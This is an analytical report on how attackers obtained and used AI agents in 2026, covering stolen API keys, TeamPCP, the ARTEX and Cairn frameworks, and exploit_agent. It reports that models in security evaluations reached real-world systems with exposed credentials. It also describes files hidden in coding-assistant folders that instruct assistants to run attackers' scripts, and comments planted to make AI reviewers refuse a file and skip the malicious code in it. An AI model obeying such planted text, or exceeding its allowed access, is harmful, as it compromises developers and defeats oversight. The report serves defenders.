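In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Its makers had connected these products to open-source programs, among them Hexstrike, to build what GTIG called an agentic AI service. The sellers, however, advertised Xanthorox as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could produce malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Criminals with their own model wouldn't have to worry about a provider closing their accounts. GTIG did not describe an attack in which anyone used Xanthorox.

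Xanthorox customers who thought they were paying for privacy were therefore sending their requests to companies that look for misuse. The service also depended on those companies continuing to allow it access, and Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service. GTIG concluded more generally that hackers struggle to develop custom models and rely on established ones.

A service like this needs API keys, and Google described a thriving black market in stolen ones. The owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's use of it. Attackers took many keys from One API and New API, programs that let people use several models through a single connection and that are popular in countries with internet censorship. These programs store their users' keys, so one badly protected copy can expose several at once. Some copies still had the default password.

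Other researchers saw the same trade at about the same time. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes decoy AI systems that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Pillar Security traced the campaign to three connected groups that found exposed systems, checked that the access worked and made money from it. Because decoys record attempts, the figure measures how hard attackers were looking for AI access but not how much they obtained.

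### Automatic sign-ups and pooled accounts

By May, two China-linked groups were trying to secure steadier access to AI. One of them, UNC6201, tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels each one. Google linked such methods to the abuse of free trials, which shifts part of the cost to the provider. GTIG did not report whether the script worked for UNC6201.

By pooling accounts, UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, could share costs and keep operating when some accounts were closed. Pooling also spreads a group's activity over many accounts, so a provider that examines them one by one sees only part of that activity. PROMPTSPY's replaceable keys serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

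Google described these developments as a shift from experimentation to "industrial-scale consumption" of AI. It didn't support this with figures for accounts or prompts, and one of its two examples was only an attempt. The pooling software is public and has harmless uses, such as letting a small team share its subscriptions. Hackers in a country that blocks foreign AI services might need an intermediary to reach them at all. So the May cases show that the groups were preparing for interruptions and perhaps for heavy use, but not that they were running agents.

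### TeamPCP: from LiteLLM to coding assistants

TeamPCP steals credentials by tampering with software that other organizations build into their own. In late March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several open-source projects, including Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, which connects a company's programs to models from different providers. According to Google's May report, the group got in through poisoned software packages and malicious changes it proposed to the projects' code. It then planted SANDCLOCK, a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems developers use to build their software. Mandiant responded to many break-ins connected with the campaign.

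LiteLLM was an attractive target because a gateway needs a key for each provider it connects to. Google warned that the compromise could expose a considerable number of AI keys, but did not report how many TeamPCP obtained. The group made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups, so AI access may at first have been a by-product.

GTIG told The Hacker News that TeamPCP used SANDCLOCK in March and April and its successor, DUSTMAKER, from April onwards. SANDCLOCK runs on Linux and also looks for cryptocurrency wallets. DUSTMAKER runs on several operating systems and focuses on credentials useful for extortion. Only DUSTMAKER interferes with AI tools, so TeamPCP added this ability within about five months of the LiteLLM attack.

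DUSTMAKER hides files in the project folders that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor use. Developers rarely look there, and Riley reported that the files pass for ordinary clutter. Techzine explains that the assistants load these files automatically, and some contain instructions for an assistant to run the attackers' scripts. Developers often give an assistant permission to run programs, and the attackers can exploit that permission without having an AI account of their own.

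The group also tried to get its code past AI reviewers. In some programs it put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons in the comments, which have no effect when a program runs. GTIG thinks the attackers wanted this text to trigger a reviewing model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse the whole file and never examine the malicious code below. None of the reports covers how often this worked. It should be easy to counter, because ordinary software has no reason to contain such requests. A company could treat a refusal as a warning and have a person check the file.

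TeamPCP also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. GTIG expects other groups to copy TeamPCP's methods, partly because its malware is now open source.

Hultquist told Riley that groups like TeamPCP are a newer category of attacker that targets companies' AI systems instead of just using AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that TeamPCP uses AI agents in its attacks. It matters more as a sign of how much access attackers can steal, since each company that adopts coding assistants creates more keys.

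### AI at the victim's expense

Mitchell reported that some infostealers, which used to concentrate on data saved in browsers, now look for coding assistants' configuration files, where API keys may be stored as plain text. The secrets stolen in the Recon operation also included API keys. Infosecurity Magazine describes Recon as designed for "offensive agentic harvesting", so GTIG was probably referring to it when it wrote of a transition from infostealers to agents.

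In April, an intruder used an exposed personal access token for GitHub, the site where many developers store their code, to enter an organization's cloud. Mitchell reported that the intruder turned on the organization's AI services, set up tools for using models, started new machines, and then requested a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The victim would have paid for all of this. Neither Mitchell nor Riley reported what the intruder wanted to run, which might have been hacking agents, a resale business, or a project unrelated to hacking.

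GTIG suspects UNC6508 of installing open models in victims' clouds, which would let the group avoid AI providers' monitoring and use computing power it didn't own. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* adds that the group had previously stayed inside some research networks for more than a year. Spies who have kept access that long could lose it if an AI provider became suspicious, so they may accept a weaker model in exchange for secrecy. The victim may still notice, because running a large model uses a lot of computing power.

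On November 2, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) and Mandiant published a separate study of such thefts, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). LLMjacking means using someone else's access to language models and leaving them with the bill. Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some cases and that the total reached $1 million at some organizations. The intruders most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group, UNC6993, also set up a fake portal for joining a community of AI users that tricked visitors into handing over active access tokens.

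GTIG found that some criminals specialize in breaking in while others resell the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one reseller, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. GTIG believes Jet Night can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys, and it identified someone who was supplying Jet Night with them. The price alone doesn't prove that the keys are stolen, because a reseller could also undercut the official price by splitting legitimate subscriptions among many customers.

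That supplier made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is more than 17 calls a second, far too many for one person typing. If the whole bill came from these calls, each cost almost $2 on average, whereas a short question usually costs a few cents at most. In that case, the requests must have been long or the answers expensive. This is what one would expect from agents, but large documents could have the same effect. GTIG has not published what Jet Night's customers were doing.

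| How attackers get access | Example | Who pays | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts and pool them | UNC5673 | The attackers, or the provider if they abuse free trials | The provider |
| Use stolen API keys | Jet Night's supplier | The owner of the key | The owner or the provider |
| Turn on AI services in a victim's cloud | The intruder with the GitHub token | The victim | The victim or the cloud company |
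| Run an open model on a victim's machines | UNC6508 (suspected) | The victim | The victim or the cloud company, if either notices |

### Stolen models

Some attackers steal the AI itself. In a case Mandiant investigated, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organization, then threatened to publish both unless the organization paid. At a company that makes AI tools for generating media, attackers stole source code, prompts and model scripts, and also used them for extortion. Infosecurity Magazine reports similar cases in the technology and pharmaceutical industries in North America and Europe.

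These thefts are weak evidence that the attackers use AI. Extortionists want whatever a company would pay to keep private, and a model for drug research wouldn't help them break into anything. UNC6508, by contrast, spies on AI research at North American universities and at medical and military institutions. A government could use such research to improve its own systems, but none of the accounts describes UNC6508 using a stolen model in an attack.

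Attempts to copy models by prompting them have also grown. The campaign in Google's February report used more than 100,000 prompts, and by September Mitchell was reporting campaigns against Google's models with more than 100 million prompts. These later campaigns covered images, audio and video as well as text. According to Morris, some used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts. People trying to copy Gemini may therefore be competing with hackers for the same stolen accounts.

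### Why stolen access became more expensive

In September, GTIG reported that the average price of AI accounts on underground markets had more than doubled in 2026. Mitchell lists accounts for Gemini, Claude, and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among those in demand. The increase could come from more demand, fewer accounts for sale, or both, so it doesn't establish that many more hackers are using AI.

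GTIG pointed to rising demand. The reports of its findings include no sales figures, which would help to test this explanation. Higher prices probably reflect growing demand if sales are also rising, but suggest a shortage if sales are falling. Kasada, a security company that monitors criminal marketplaces, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day three months earlier, while supply hardly changed.

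This supports GTIG's explanation, but sales started at only six a day, so a single large seller or a newly monitored marketplace could account for much of the increase. Kasada concludes that attackers are "now running on AI", but a sale doesn't show what the buyer did with the account.

Providers have reduced supply by closing accounts. Jet Night also announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and canceled their keys. Closures can increase sales without increasing use, since a customer whose account lasts a week has to buy four a month. Meanwhile, infostealers and TeamPCP have increased supply by stealing keys from new places. If they added more access than providers and victims removed, demand must have risen even faster to push prices up. No one has published the figures needed to check this.

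Sellers may also now offer more premium subscriptions and fewer basic ones, which would raise the average price even if each kind costs the same as before. Increases in official prices also let thieves charge more while still undercutting them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions, and attributes the growth of the illicit market partly to the rising cost of using the best models.

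Demand probably rose, but the buyers aren't necessarily hackers. A programmer who wants a cheap coding assistant has as much reason to use Jet Night as a criminal who wants to scan for flaws. The trade is also older than the attacks by agents in Google's reports. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, notes that the technique isn't new but that the market around it has matured. Google expects criminals to start preferring LLMjacking to cryptojacking, which means using victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

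Reliability may now be a bigger problem for hackers than price. Jet Night costs only $60 a month, but an agent that depends on it may stop working whenever a victim cancels a key.

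## ARTEX and the November 2026 report

To run agents, an attacker needs access to a model and software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to organize its tasks. The hacker in the May issue combined several programs to get this, and one of the China-linked groups in the September issue was trying to design its own system. Attackers can also download ready-made software such as ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing platform, public since July 2026, in which several AI agents share the work. GTIG and Mandiant warned about ARTEX on October 30, and the FBI did on November 13. GTIG named it again in the AI Threat Tracker of November 16.

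### How the agents share the work

The person running ARTEX gives it a target and an objective. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a planner agent then breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry these out with security tools. ARTEX uses a shared graph, a network of linked facts, to record the systems the agents find, the weaknesses in those systems and the progress of the work.

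The shared record makes the division of labor useful. For example, if one worker finds a password in a forgotten file, another can try it on a login page elsewhere. ARTEX comes with a lasting memory, whereas the hacker in the May issue had to add Graphiti to Hexstrike to give the agent one.

Kidwai writes that the agents in such frameworks search a website for exposed files and flaws, probe its login system and test its password-reset feature. If a security system blocks them, they change their network address and try again. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) adds that the agents do especially well against systems that companies tend to neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. A human attacker with limited time would probably concentrate on the main website, but agents can check the rest with little extra effort.

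ARTEX relies on outside models that operators connect to it. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, Grok and several Chinese models among them. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI says this is because they are capable and cheap, and have no observable guardrails when someone presents the work as penetration testing. The FBI calls ARTEX's workers "super intelligence (SI) agents", but they run on these same publicly available models.

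Gemini is not on the FBI's list. GTIG's best source on attackers has been their Gemini accounts, which probably reveal little about ARTEX. To follow ARTEX, GTIG has to rely more on evidence from break-ins, exposed servers and other companies' research, which differs from most of the evidence in the February issue.

Cisco Talos, the security research group that found CLOSEDQUORUM, wrote that ARTEX needs relatively little input once a task begins. Before that, people have to choose the target, the objective and the model, and find a way to pay for the model. Afterward, someone has to use or sell whatever the agents steal. ARTEX doesn't include command-and-control software, and Talos found it on servers alongside separate tools for phishing and remote control. The people running those servers seem to have used ARTEX as one part of a larger operation.

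Some attackers have found a way to avoid paying for the model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon study of China-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to run the models that found more keys. Such an operation costs its operators very little as long as the agents find new keys faster than victims cancel the old ones.

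### From a public release to an FBI notice

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub. The FBI, Talos and Marchive (2026), in *Test d'intrusion*, date the release to July, while Greig dates it to August. According to the FBI, various attackers have used it since at least August against organizations around the world, in industries including finance, health care and defense. Talos attributes most of the activity to criminals seeking money and to attackers with links to China.

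The developer said that ARTEX was for authorized tests within a defined scope. On October 8, after reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and took it off GitHub. By then other people had copied it. The FBI found that copies and modified versions were still available in November, along with a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

One of the best-known attacks involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported on October 23 that Storm-0940, a China-linked group, had targeted hundreds of organizations in this campaign. In some of them, it gained privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has. Greig reports that Microsoft also attributed the use of ARTEX in this attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. In the September issue,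 the China-linked groups building automated systems had no success that GTIG knew of, but in this attack a state-backed group succeeded with a system that someone else had built.

GTIG and Mandiant published their joint guide a week later. In it, Google recalled that its September report had described "forward leaning adversaries" who were beginning to move from prompting to agents. The guide itself uses much stronger language, offering advice against "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The two publications came out less than eight weeks apart, but the events they cover are further apart. The September report covered the second quarter, before ARTEX was public. According to the FBI's dating, attackers had already started using ARTEX by the time that report came out.

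The FBI's notice of November 13 added a government agency's authority to the warning, but it cites other publications for most of its main figures. Because the notice largely collects what security companies had already found, its figures do not independently confirm theirs. Amazon and Talos published their own findings on the same day, and GTIG's tracker came out three days later. GTIG was therefore one of several organizations reporting the same change.

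### What the figures measure

*Inside ARTEX* (2026), which the security company Check Point published on November 5, identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX. Of these, 1,608 were live and publicly accessible at the time. The other 949 may have belonged to people who had deleted ARTEX, moved it or hidden it from the public internet.

The FBI reported more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles, the web pages operators use to control the agents. Greig traces that number to Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems. It is so close to Check Point's figure of 1,608 that both may come from the same or very similar scans.

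A system that hosts ARTEX may belong to a company testing its own network, a researcher studying the tool, or a student who installed it out of curiosity, so its presence doesn't prove an attack. But Check Point saw attackers at work inside some operators' consoles, where they set an objective and left the agents to pursue it. This shows that some of the 2,557 systems belonged to attackers, but not how many.

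Both attackers and legitimate testers may be running the exposed copies of ARTEX, as appears to be the case with Cairn, another open-source framework that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study for the security company NorForge, linked more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels to probable attacks and found a considerable number that appeared to belong to legitimate testers. Scans also miss copies behind firewalls, as the FBI pointed out, and attackers who protect their consoles are the most likely to be careful in other ways. The count is therefore a minimum for copies of ARTEX and does not reliably indicate the number of attackers.

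The FBI reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, but its notice gives neither the number of such intrusions nor a typical time. The notice cites the same source for this figure and for the number of customers affected by the ConnectWise attack. If the fast intrusions were part of that campaign, the attackers may have had an advantage because they came in through a supplier that the victims already trusted.

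The three hours and the six-hour theft measure different things, so they don't show that attackers halved their time. The six hours probably left out the first break-in, while the three hours end when the attackers have privileged access, when they may not yet have stolen anything.

The FBI's two victim counts also use different units. One is about 67,000 people whose personal information criminals stole from South Korean financial institutions. The other is more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas in a shared cloud service) that the ConnectWise attack made accessible. The attackers did not necessarily enter all of them. Arghire's account of hundreds of targets, with privileged access in some, suggests that well under 2,250 organizations suffered serious harm.

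Most of these figures leave out failed attacks, so they can't show how often the agents succeed. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) is an exception. It reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organizations and gained access or data at 10 of them. The success rate was about half at most, because there may have been more targets. That is high if the attackers chose targets for their value, but less impressive if they chose organizations that already looked vulnerable.

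| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557, including 1,608 live | Check Point | Systems that had hosted ARTEX for any purpose |
| Under three hours | FBI | Time from initial targeting to privileged access in some intrusions |
| About 67,000 | FBI | People whose data criminals stole from South Korean financial institutions |
| More than 2,250 | FBI | Customers' cloud areas that the ConnectWise attack made accessible |
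| 10 of at least 19 | Mirko Zorz | Organizations where one group using Cairn gained access or data |

### The threshold in GTIG's title

GTIG called its November issue *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026) reports that, according to GTIG's analysts, the threat has reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The threshold is therefore lower than full autonomy.

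If the threshold is taken literally, attackers had crossed it before November, both in the six-hour theft and in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. GTIG may have wanted more than an isolated case before judging the threat as a whole. By November there were many more cases, involving criminals, state-backed hackers and several frameworks. That is a real change, though more in how common such attacks are than in what the agents can do.

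Amazon reached a similar conclusion. Greig reported that its security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that frameworks like ARTEX had moved from experiments to "sustained, multi-objective offensive operations". Their agreement is more persuasive because Amazon runs a very large cloud business and sees different evidence from Google. But both companies sell security products, and neither published a count of agentic attacks over time.

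Google made a second claim in its publicity for the report, which is easy to confuse with the threshold. The Hill quotes a statement that attackers use AI frameworks to study software updates and build attacks "all without human involvement". The claim is about one kind of attack, and the main evidence for it is a program called exploit_agent.

### The exploit_agent case

GTIG discovered exploit_agent on a server exposed to the internet. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the program examines updates from software developers, identifies the flaws they fix and creates attacks for computers that haven't been updated. It can then try those attacks without a hacker directing each step.

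An update helps an attacker because comparing the new version of a program with the old one shows what the developer changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing, and they call a flaw that is already public and fixed an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* notes that patch diffing has traditionally required a skilled researcher.

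It is still easier than finding a zero-day, because an n-day's update narrows the search from a whole program to a few changed lines. In May, GTIG attributed the discovery of a zero-day partly to AI.

Capstone Technologies Group reports that this was the first time GTIG had identified attackers using an AI framework to both find and exploit flaws without human intervention. APT45's thousands of prompts had also concerned known flaws. The difference is that exploit_agent connects the steps, so nobody has to read the model's analysis, turn it into an exploit or decide where to try it.

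The server also contained data stolen from victims, along with tools for searching networks, breaking into accounts and installing malware. The operator may have used those tools, rather than exploit_agent, to get the data. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked, and it acknowledged that some exploits written by AI fail. The case is strong evidence that someone built an automated system for exploiting n-days and used it in real attacks, but much weaker evidence that the system works well.

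A person was involved here too. Evidence on the server pointed to an interest in French websites in media, entertainment and education, and nothing about studying updates would lead a program to French sites in particular. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that clues in Russian suggested a Russian-speaking operator. Such clues are weak evidence of where someone lives or whom they work for, and they are easy to plant. The headline of Otto's article called this the first fully automated AI cyberattack, but GTIG had described it only as the first case it had identified. The automation also covered only finding and exploiting flaws, not everything from choosing victims to profiting from them.

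The main consequence for defenders is that they have less time to install updates. Waiting three weeks has always been risky, but the risk used to depend partly on whether a skilled attacker chose to study that particular update. A system like exploit_agent could study every update for a popular product as soon as it appears. Hultquist made much the same point in Google's statement, which Matthews reported, saying that most attackers still pursue "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

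### The other cases in the November issue

GTIG also observed Cairn in intrusions against several organizations, including some in the US aerospace sector. The published accounts don't specify how much of the work the agents did. An attacker might use Cairn for an entire break-in or only to scan for weaknesses.

A third tool, based on a framework called PentAGI, scanned organizations across Asia for weaknesses. On its own, this is weak support for the threshold, because scanning is only one stage of an attack. Operators can watch PentAGI's agents through a web page. Talos searched Censys for pages with PentAGI in their title and found more than 700 reachable pages, a count with the same limits as Check Point's.

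GTIG grouped these frameworks with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Talos describes another, Hephaestus, which operators can control entirely through the messaging app Telegram. Because there are several such frameworks, the November findings are less likely to depend on one unusually successful program.

The evidence about state-backed groups is more mixed. Capstone Technologies Group lists China's Leaky Castle, Iran's APT42 and North Korea's UNC1069 (which GTIG now also calls Midnight Neptune) among those that have adopted language models, but that can mean ordinary prompting, as it did for APT42 in February. Storm-0940's use of ARTEX remains a better example of a state-backed group using agents.

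Kidwai also reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month at the same time in 2025. The article presents this under a heading about AI cyberattacks, but the figure covers all zero-days, some of which attackers may have found without AI. A single month can also be unusual. The figures are consistent with AI helping people find flaws, but they can't show that AI caused the increase.

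### Whether GTIG withdrew its September statement

None of the coverage of the November issue reports that GTIG withdrew its September statement on full autonomy. The narrow version of that statement concerns only zero-days, so exploit_agent doesn't contradict it.

The broader version, which covers every kind of attack, is harder to reconcile with the new case. GTIG could still argue that a pipeline isn't fully autonomous if a person chooses the targets and uses the stolen data. Even if exploit_agent counts as fully autonomous, a later discovery would make the statement out of date without making it a mistake. Capstone Technologies Group reports that GTIG expects human involvement to decline further, which implies that people are still involved.

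Talos uses the word "full" differently again. It wrote that it had seen "full automation of the attack chain" by these frameworks, but predicted in the same article that they would most likely learn to move through a victim's network and steal data autonomously. Those are two of the main stages of most break-ins, so Talos's "full" chain appears to end earlier than many readers would assume. The FBI, by contrast, describes ARTEX as automating phases from reconnaissance to data theft.

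Within a week of GTIG's report, news emerged of an attack that would have contradicted even the narrow version of its statement. *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Amazon uncovered attacks on universities in which agents found a zero-day and gained root access (complete control of a machine) without human guidance. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, in which the agents exploited a flaw in an AI application for medical imaging after a day of failed attempts to break in.

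The agents succeeded because they kept trying after a day of failed attempts, whereas most accounts of agentic attacks emphasize speed. A criminal looking for easy victims might well have moved on by then. It's harder to judge how difficult the flaw was to find. Specialized applications often receive less scrutiny than widely used products, so this one may have contained a fairly simple mistake that nobody had looked for.

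A person presumably still chose to attack universities and started the agents. Even so, the system both found an unknown flaw and used it on a real target, a combination GTIG had not seen in September. GTIG's statement may still accurately record what GTIG had observed, but attackers have now gone beyond what it describes.

### The case for publishing attack tools

Penetration testers, like attackers, want tools such as ARTEX to find weaknesses in computer systems. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) points out that security teams use such software to probe their own defenses before attackers do. Skilled human testers are expensive, so a small hospital or a town council may rarely be able to hire them. Agents could repeat a test whenever the organization changes its systems. Publishing the code also lets security companies run the tool in a laboratory and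 learn to recognize it.

The main argument against publishing such a system is that it saves attackers the work of building one. Talos concluded that ARTEX's open-source release, and the copies that remained afterwards, "almost certainly facilitated adoption" by different groups. ARTEX could have saved the two China-linked groups in GTIG's September issue much of the work of designing their own attack systems.

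Publication is also hard to reverse. Autumn-27 removed the original in October, yet Check Point and the FBI were still describing widespread use in November. A developer who wants to limit abuse has to decide how before releasing the tool, when nobody has abused it yet. The developer could restrict it to customers whose identity has been checked, but this would exclude some of the small organizations that most need a free tool.

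Defenders of publication can reply that ARTEX's absence would have made little difference, because attackers already had alternatives. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported that at least three groups had used Cairn to steal money and to keep long-term access to victims' systems. Without ARTEX, some of its users would probably have chosen Cairn or PentAGI. This is a reasonable defense of any single developer, but a weaker defense of publishing such tools in general, since the alternatives are available only because other developers published them.

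Testing with these tools helps defenders only if somebody repairs the flaws it finds, and many organizations already struggle to install the updates they have. The operator of exploit_agent targeted this weakness. Finding more flaws would help a company with a capable security team, but a company that takes a month to install an update may gain only a longer list of problems, and an attacker needs just one of them.

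NorForge warned that the legitimate testers who left their Cairn panels exposed may have put their clients in danger. If a panel records a client's weaknesses, anyone who finds it can use them to plan an attack.

The FBI further argues that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks. This is plausible because the operator can describe a goal in ordinary language, but the campaigns in the notice don't establish it. Storm-0940 is a state-backed group, and the notice doesn't describe the skills of the criminals who attacked South Korean institutions. A convincing example would be an attacker who had failed at such break-ins before and succeeded with ARTEX.

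### Recognizable traces and the time to react

The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to trigger alerts, and Google said that autonomous tools often leave traces that security teams can identify. For example, an agent that tries hundreds of web addresses in quick succession looks different from an employee doing normal work.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reported on December 1 that Amazon executives had said recognizing an attack is only useful if there is still time to stop it. They said that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces. If an analyst takes four hours to investigate an alert, an intruder who needs under three hours to gain privileged access may already have it.

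Intruders can blend in because only some of their activity is easy to notice. The FBI lists attacks that used stolen credentials or a partner's legitimate access. Such an intruder can look like an ordinary user to a security system until the agents start exploring.

Automatic defenses can respond without waiting for an analyst. In one example from the FBI's notice, agents tried to reach domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts across a Windows network), but security software on the machines blocked them. The agents' operators understand this obstacle, since the FBI also saw ARTEX looking for Windows computers that lacked a particular security program. Gaps in protection may matter more than they used to, because agents can search a large network for a single unprotected machine.

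Hultquist concluded that defenders must "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Google sells such products, but the FBI's example suggests a less ambitious first step of installing existing protection on every machine and letting it block suspicious actions automatically.

The traces may not last, because ARTEX's code is public and anyone can change the features that security software recognizes. Google expects such tools to become harder to detect. Changing how the agents behave is more difficult. For example, an account that checks its permissions faster than a person could type is suspicious whichever framework controls it.

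## How fast attackers took up AI agents

Attackers were misusing ARTEX within about two months of its release. Almost a year earlier, a state-backed group had used AI to carry out much of an espionage campaign, and a theft that took less than six hours happened between the two. Each of these could be evidence of how fast attackers have taken up AI agents, but they measure different things.

### Three meanings of speed

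The time until first known use is the time between a technology becoming available and the first known case of attackers trying it on a real target. One reliable, dated case is enough to measure it, although someone may later find an earlier one.

Spread is how many attackers use agents and in what share of their attacks. Measuring it requires counting attacks the same way at different times.

Duration is how long a single attack takes, which depends heavily on where the clock starts and stops.

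How fast attacks run and how fast attackers adopt agents can change separately. One skilled group could carry out three-hour attacks for years without anyone copying it. Thousands of criminals could also adopt agents that work no faster than an experienced person, simply because agents cost less.

| Meaning of speed | Evidence it requires | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first known use | One reliable case with a date | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted; the first misuse of ARTEX |
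| Spread among attackers | Repeated counts made in the same way | The frameworks in Google's November issue; British and Japanese reports from the autumn |
| Duration of a single attack | A clear start and end | The six-hour theft; the FBI's intrusions of under three hours |

The six-hour theft is good evidence of how long such a theft can take. It also shows that criminals had started using agents this way by then. But it involved only one attacker, so it provides almost no evidence of how many others were doing the same.

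### Counting the days between events

Google published the February and September issues 208 days apart, on February 12 and September 8. It described events after a much longer delay in September than in February, so the seven months between the issues don't measure how long hackers took to get from asking questions to running agents.

The evidence in GTIG's February report came from a quarter that ended on December 31, 43 days before publication. The theft described in the September report took place between April 1 and June 30, 70 to 160 days before publication. The reports appeared 208 days apart, but the theft happened 91 to 181 days, or roughly three to six months, after the earlier quarter ended.

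Even this range doesn't show how long attackers took to adopt agents. It starts at the end of a period in which GTIG had not seen agents in real attacks, though attackers might have been using them undetected. It also ends with the most dramatic case, not the earliest. In May, GTIG had already described an agent that chose between scanning programs while examining a Japanese company. If that happened between the February and May issues, it came 43 to 131 days after the end of the period covered by the February issue.

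The gap between release and first use by attackers is easier to calculate for ARTEX because it has a release date. The FBI's dates allow a gap of at most 61 days, if the developer published ARTEX on July 1 and attackers first used it on August 31. The true gap may be a few weeks or even less. Greig gives a later release date of August, which would make it shorter still.

| Interval | Length in days | What it measures |
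|---|---|---|
| February issue to September issue | 208 | Google's publishing schedule |
| End of the February window to the six-hour theft | 91 to 181 | The gap between two sets of GTIG's observations |
| Release of ARTEX to its first reported misuse | 61 at most | How soon attackers began using one ready-made tool |
| First reported misuse of ARTEX to GTIG and Mandiant's guide | 60 at least | How long Google's public guidance took to follow |

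The last two rows show why reports are a poor guide to timing. Attackers took at most two months to start using ARTEX, and GTIG and Mandiant's guide followed at least two months after that. Investigators first had to notice the attacks, work out what had happened and write advice, so a company that waits for such a report before it prepares will probably be late.

The ARTEX figure is for a finished product that anyone could download, so it is not a guide to how long attackers would take to adopt a new model that they had to connect to tools themselves.

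### Agents in attacks before February 2026

Anthropic's case moves the first known use of agents back to September 2025. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly 30 targets around the world, with some success. The AI carried out attacks itself rather than only giving advice.

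Anthropic detected the activity in September, before the quarter that GTIG's February issue covers, and published the case in November, during that quarter. So attackers were using agents against real targets at least six months before the six-hour theft, and before the quarter in which GTIG saw no such use.

It is harder to say how long attackers took to adopt agents, because agents became capable of hacking gradually. Security Today reports that evaluations had shown AI's cyber capabilities doubling in six months. An agent that failed in the spring of 2025 might have been useful by the autumn, so attackers who seemed slow to adopt agents may have been waiting for ones that worked.

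By the summer of 2026, the models' abilities were probably no longer the main obstacle to attackers using agents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. One of these incidents affected Hugging Face. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) treats it as a demonstration that agents can find a flaw, confirm it, build an attack and use it with limited human intervention.

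No criminal was behind these incidents, so they are not examples of attackers adopting agents. But they suggest that attackers who had no working agents by then lacked something else, such as reliable access to a model, the money to run it, a way around its safeguards, or any interest in changing methods that already worked.

Attackers didn't need the newest models. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and said Mythos's safeguards made it much less useful for such work.

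### How long a single attack takes

Anthropic's report also gives several durations that can be compared with those from GTIG and the FBI. They describe activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and demands money not to publish it.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour theft (GTIG) | Planning of the campaign | Theft of thousands of credentials | Under six hours |
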